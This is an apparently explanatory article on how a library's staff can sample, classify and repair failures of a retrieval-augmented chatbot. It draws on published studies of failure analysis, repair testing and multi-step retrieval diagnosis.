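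The sample is too small to show whether false matches outnumbered retrieval errors, because the estimated difference is 30, with a margin of about 66. The sample does show that missing answers, which include the correct refusals, outnumbered retrieval errors. The estimated difference there is 100, with a margin of about 68. If the staff check a second month in the same way and the chatbot has not changed, combining the two samples will narrow the margins on the monthly averages by about 30%.

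Checking only the questions that got a thumbs-down would be quicker, but the staff could not use them to estimate the total number of each kind of failure, because they would not know what share of each kind users had rated. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 20% of retrieval errors but only 10% of false matches, because instructions for a printed book look plausible to someone with an e-book. The staff would then find 20 retrieval errors and 13 false matches, and wrongly conclude that the search was the larger problem. Thumbs-downs can also overrepresent long conversations. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of AIDA, Amazon's assistant for employees, gave negative feedback in 2.65% of conversations with several exchanges and 0.9% of those with only one.

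### Which repairs come first

By these estimates, new entries could help with up to 200 questions, better ranking with up to 100, and a lower threshold with up to 60.

The real gains would be smaller. Of the 200 missing answers, 40 are on subjects the library does not cover, such as football. The search would also have to find the new entries. If its recall stayed at 80%, entries for the other 160 questions would produce about 128 right answers. Three entries, on e-books, parking and printing, would cover 100 of those questions and produce about 80 right answers.

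The staff can set a tighter limit on how many retrieval errors better ranking could fix by checking where the right entry ranked in each one. If the right entry was among the logged candidates in 14 of the 20 sampled errors, a reranker could fix up to about 70 of the month's 100.

Suppose a lower threshold makes the chatbot answer 40 of the 60 questions it needlessly refused, all with the right entry ranked first, but also 35 of the 70 it correctly refused. The library would gain 40 right answers and 35 false matches. Adding users' wording to the right entries would be safer.

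On these figures, the library should write the three entries first, then improve the wording of existing ones, and leave the threshold unchanged for now. It should still fix any dangerous wrong answer before doing this work, however rare that answer is.

Before making repairs, the staff can group failures that may share a cause. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) distinguishes a failure, which an observer notices, from the fault that causes it, and groups failures whose retrieved passages overlap strongly. If E1 ranks above E2 for 12 failed questions about cards, one change to E2 may fix most of those failures.

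### How researchers have sorted real failures

The clearest example comes from a system called TeachMe, described by Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*. TeachMe answers multiple-choice science questions and stores facts that users supply to correct its mistakes. For each new question, it retrieves up to five of these facts by word matching. The researchers examined 50 of its remaining errors:

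| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The fact was stored, but the search missed it | 27 (54%) |
| Nobody had stored the fact | 12 (24%) |
| The system retrieved the fact but reasoned badly | 6 (12%) |
| The system reasoned well but scored a wrong answer higher | 5 (10%) |

The dataset lists the key fact behind each question, so the researchers could tell failed searches from missing facts by checking whether that fact was in the memory. A library has no such list and must look for anything that would answer the user. With only 50 errors, the share caused by failed searches could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%, but failed searches still caused many more errors than missing facts did.

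Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also examined 50 questions that TeachMe answered wrongly before receiving feedback and correctly afterwards. In 12 of these, it retrieved an irrelevant fact and reached the right answer through incoherent reasoning. Checking some correct answers can therefore uncover search problems that have not yet caused a wrong answer.

The AIDA study covers many more failures but is less informative about the database. Of 1,915 user needs, the chatbot failed to meet 427. Three language models voted on the cause of each failure, and people settled cases where all three disagreed. The most common cause was "retrieval failure" (164), followed by misunderstood questions (116) and "incorrect retrieval" (70). But the list of causes has no category for questions that fall within the chatbot's subject but aren't answered in any document. The published instructions to the models include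 the conversation but no separate search of the documents, so some of the 234 failures in the two retrieval categories may be cases where the documents didn't contain the answer.

The published instructions number the causes differently from the paper's list, so the labels on the largest groups would be wrong if the researchers counted the codes without converting them. The models and human reviewers also disagreed about the cause in 17% of cases.

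Some log studies describe failed questions without establishing why they failed. In *An Approach for Ex-Post-Facto Analysis of Knowledge Graph-Driven Chatbots*, Jalota, Trivedi and colleagues studied two years of logs from the DBpedia Chatbot, which answers questions from DBpedia, a large database of linked facts, and questions about the DBpedia project itself. The logs contain 90,800 messages. The chatbot asked for feedback 28,953 times and received 7,561 responses, of which 4,155 were negative.

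Jalota and colleagues report that users marked about 6.9% of the chatbot's responses as incorrect. That appears to be a share of all the chatbot's messages, including its requests for feedback. Users responded negatively to 14% of those requests. The researchers point out that neither kind of figure would represent all dissatisfied users, because feedback was optional.

They then labelled 1,000 failed messages by the kind of thing the user had asked about, such as a person or a place, and tested whether two programs could recognise the names. DBpedia Spotlight, which the chatbot's developers could use to link names to database entries, recognised 69.2% of the people and 46.1% of the places. spaCy recognised 41.3% of the people and 42.2% of the places. This points to a likely weakness, because a system that misses the name in "Who is Jimmy Wales?" has little to search for. But the researchers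 did not run the same test on successful questions, so recognition may have been just as poor there. They also did not check whether the database could answer the failed questions.

### Repairing one stage and running the question again

A diagnosis from the log can still be wrong. To test it, staff can correct one stage by hand, leave the others unchanged and run the question again. For example, if a RAG chatbot gave the wrong reply about renewing a card, staff can give the language model only E2. A correct reply would suggest that the search results caused the failure. Another wrong reply would show that the model also has a problem.

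Nushi, Kamar and colleagues used this method in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) on a system that writes captions for photographs. One part of the system lists the objects and activities in the picture, a second writes possible captions, and a third chooses the best. Paid workers corrected the output of each part for 1,000 images, and the system then continued from the corrected output.

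| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the first part to help more than improvements to the third. The test showed the opposite before anyone had spent time building a better version of either. Correcting all three parts and evaluating the results cost $1,850. The measured improvements are upper limits, since real software would not match the workers' corrections every time.

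A correct repair can also make the result worse. When an image-captioning system wrongly detected a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed the computer from its detections. The caption-writing part gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so the new caption described a person instead.

Stronger components can work badly together in RAG systems too. *RAGExplorer* describes a user who replaced a small embedding model and a small reranker with larger ones. Accuracy fell from 59% to 55% because the larger embedding model retrieved more passages that resembled the answer, and the reranker put some of them above the right ones. So the library should rerun both the questions that failed and those that used to work.

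Language models add another difficulty because their replies can vary even when nothing has changed. Jiang and colleagues tested new instructions meant to stop their chatbot asking unnecessary clarifying questions. On 288 user questions, one model asked for clarification 145 times with the old instructions, and 128 times when the researchers ran the same instructions again. With the new instructions, it asked 101 times. That was 44 fewer than in the first run, but the new instructions could account for only 27 of those. The model also failed to ask for necessary details nine times with the new instructions, compared with four in the repeat run.

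When staff rerun only the failed questions after a repair, some will succeed by luck, so staff should compare the repaired chatbot with a new run of the old one on the same questions. A chatbot that returns stored answers word for word will normally give the same result each time, which makes its tests easier to interpret.

### When one search depends on another

Some RAG systems search several times, using the results of one search to write the next query. An early error can then spread and make several later steps look faulty. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) presents a system that tries to find the earliest failure and redo only the work from that point. This saves computation if the system picks the right step.

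In *When Failures Propagate* (August 2026), Pothuru, Setty and Vidra tested how often such diagnoses are right. They damaged one search step, let the system continue, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. Because they had planted the fault, they knew the correct diagnosis for each run.

They compared two kinds of repair test with a language-model judge that read the record of the run. In one test, they repaired a step, kept the later search results and asked for a new answer. In the other, they repaired a step and reran everything after it. In both tests, they started at step 1 and counted the first step whose repair led to a right answer as the cause. The table shows how often each method identified the faulty step when the fault was a wrong fact in otherwise relevant text.

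| Method | Fault at step 1 (91 runs) | Fault at step 2 (51 runs) | Fault at step 3 (35 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair one step, keep later results | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Repair one step, redo later steps | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

The high figures for step 1 are weak evidence that the tests can find the faulty step, because they always tried step 1 first. A method that always chose step 1 would score 100% there and 0% elsewhere, and one method, adapted from *Doctor-RAG*, got that result. At step 2, the difference between the judge's 49% and the better repair test's 59% could be due to chance (p = 0.33). The repair tests could try only two steps per run, so they never reached step 3.

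Results were worse when the researchers replaced or removed search results, or added false or outdated claims to them. The judge was right in 25–43% of those runs, depending on the step, and the repair test that kept later results was right in 25–51%. All these methods also used the right answer to the user's question, which library staff may not have when they start investigating.

The methods can give different results for the same run. In one run, the system had to find the country that set up a truth commission with Indonesia and then name its president. The researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the results of step 2, and the system answered that the president's name was not available. The judge identified step 3 as the cause, and the repair test that redid later steps pointed to step 1. The repair test that kept the later results pointed to step 2, which was correct.

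Repair tests can miss the step that caused the failure or identify the wrong one. If the tester repairs an early step but keeps later results that came from the error, the answer may stay wrong, and the tester will rule out the true cause. Repairing a later step may correct the answer, and the tester will then mistake a consequence of the error for its cause. If the tester instead reruns the later steps after each repair, a repair at step 1 also replaces the bad results at step 2, so the answer may become correct even though step 1 was never at fault. That probably explains much of the 14%.

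The library's chatbot searches once and returns one entry, so staff have far fewer steps to confuse when they trace a failed question. If the chatbot began to rewrite follow-up questions or search repeatedly, staff would have trouble telling which step failed, and the log should then keep the search text and results for every step.

### Failures with two causes

Sometimes no single repair works. Suppose a user asks the library's chatbot, "Borrowing card stopped working, renew?" E1, about renewing a book, scores 0.58, and E2, about renewing a card, scores 0.55. Both are below the threshold of 0.60, so the user gets the fallback reply.

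| Repair | What the chatbot replies |
|---|---|
| None | "Sorry, I don't know." |
| Lower the threshold to 0.50 | How to renew a borrowed book |
| Put E2 first but keep its score | "Sorry, I don't know." |
| Both | How to renew a library card |

Staff who tried each repair separately would wrongly conclude that neither the ranking nor the threshold caused the failure. For this reason, Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of repairs. Six possible repairs already give 63 combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical, but the log can narrow the choice. Here it shows that E2 came second and that its score was too low.

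A weakness later in the process can also hide the benefit of a good repair. When the developers of the Zanzibar assistant installed a better embedding model, the share of relevant passages among its search results rose from 27.0% to 39.6% on a set of clinical cases from Kenya. The share of key facts in its answers barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.6%, and was higher, at 17.8%, without any retrieved text. The assistant uses a small language model that can run on a phone, and *MAM-AI* concludes that this model limited the answers more than the search did.

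For the monthly totals, staff can count each failure once, under its earliest cause, as Piskala and colleagues did for AIDA. But they should still work through the remaining questions and note any other problems they find. Otherwise, when the library improves its search, the new search will seem to have caused generation failures that poor retrieval had previously hidden.
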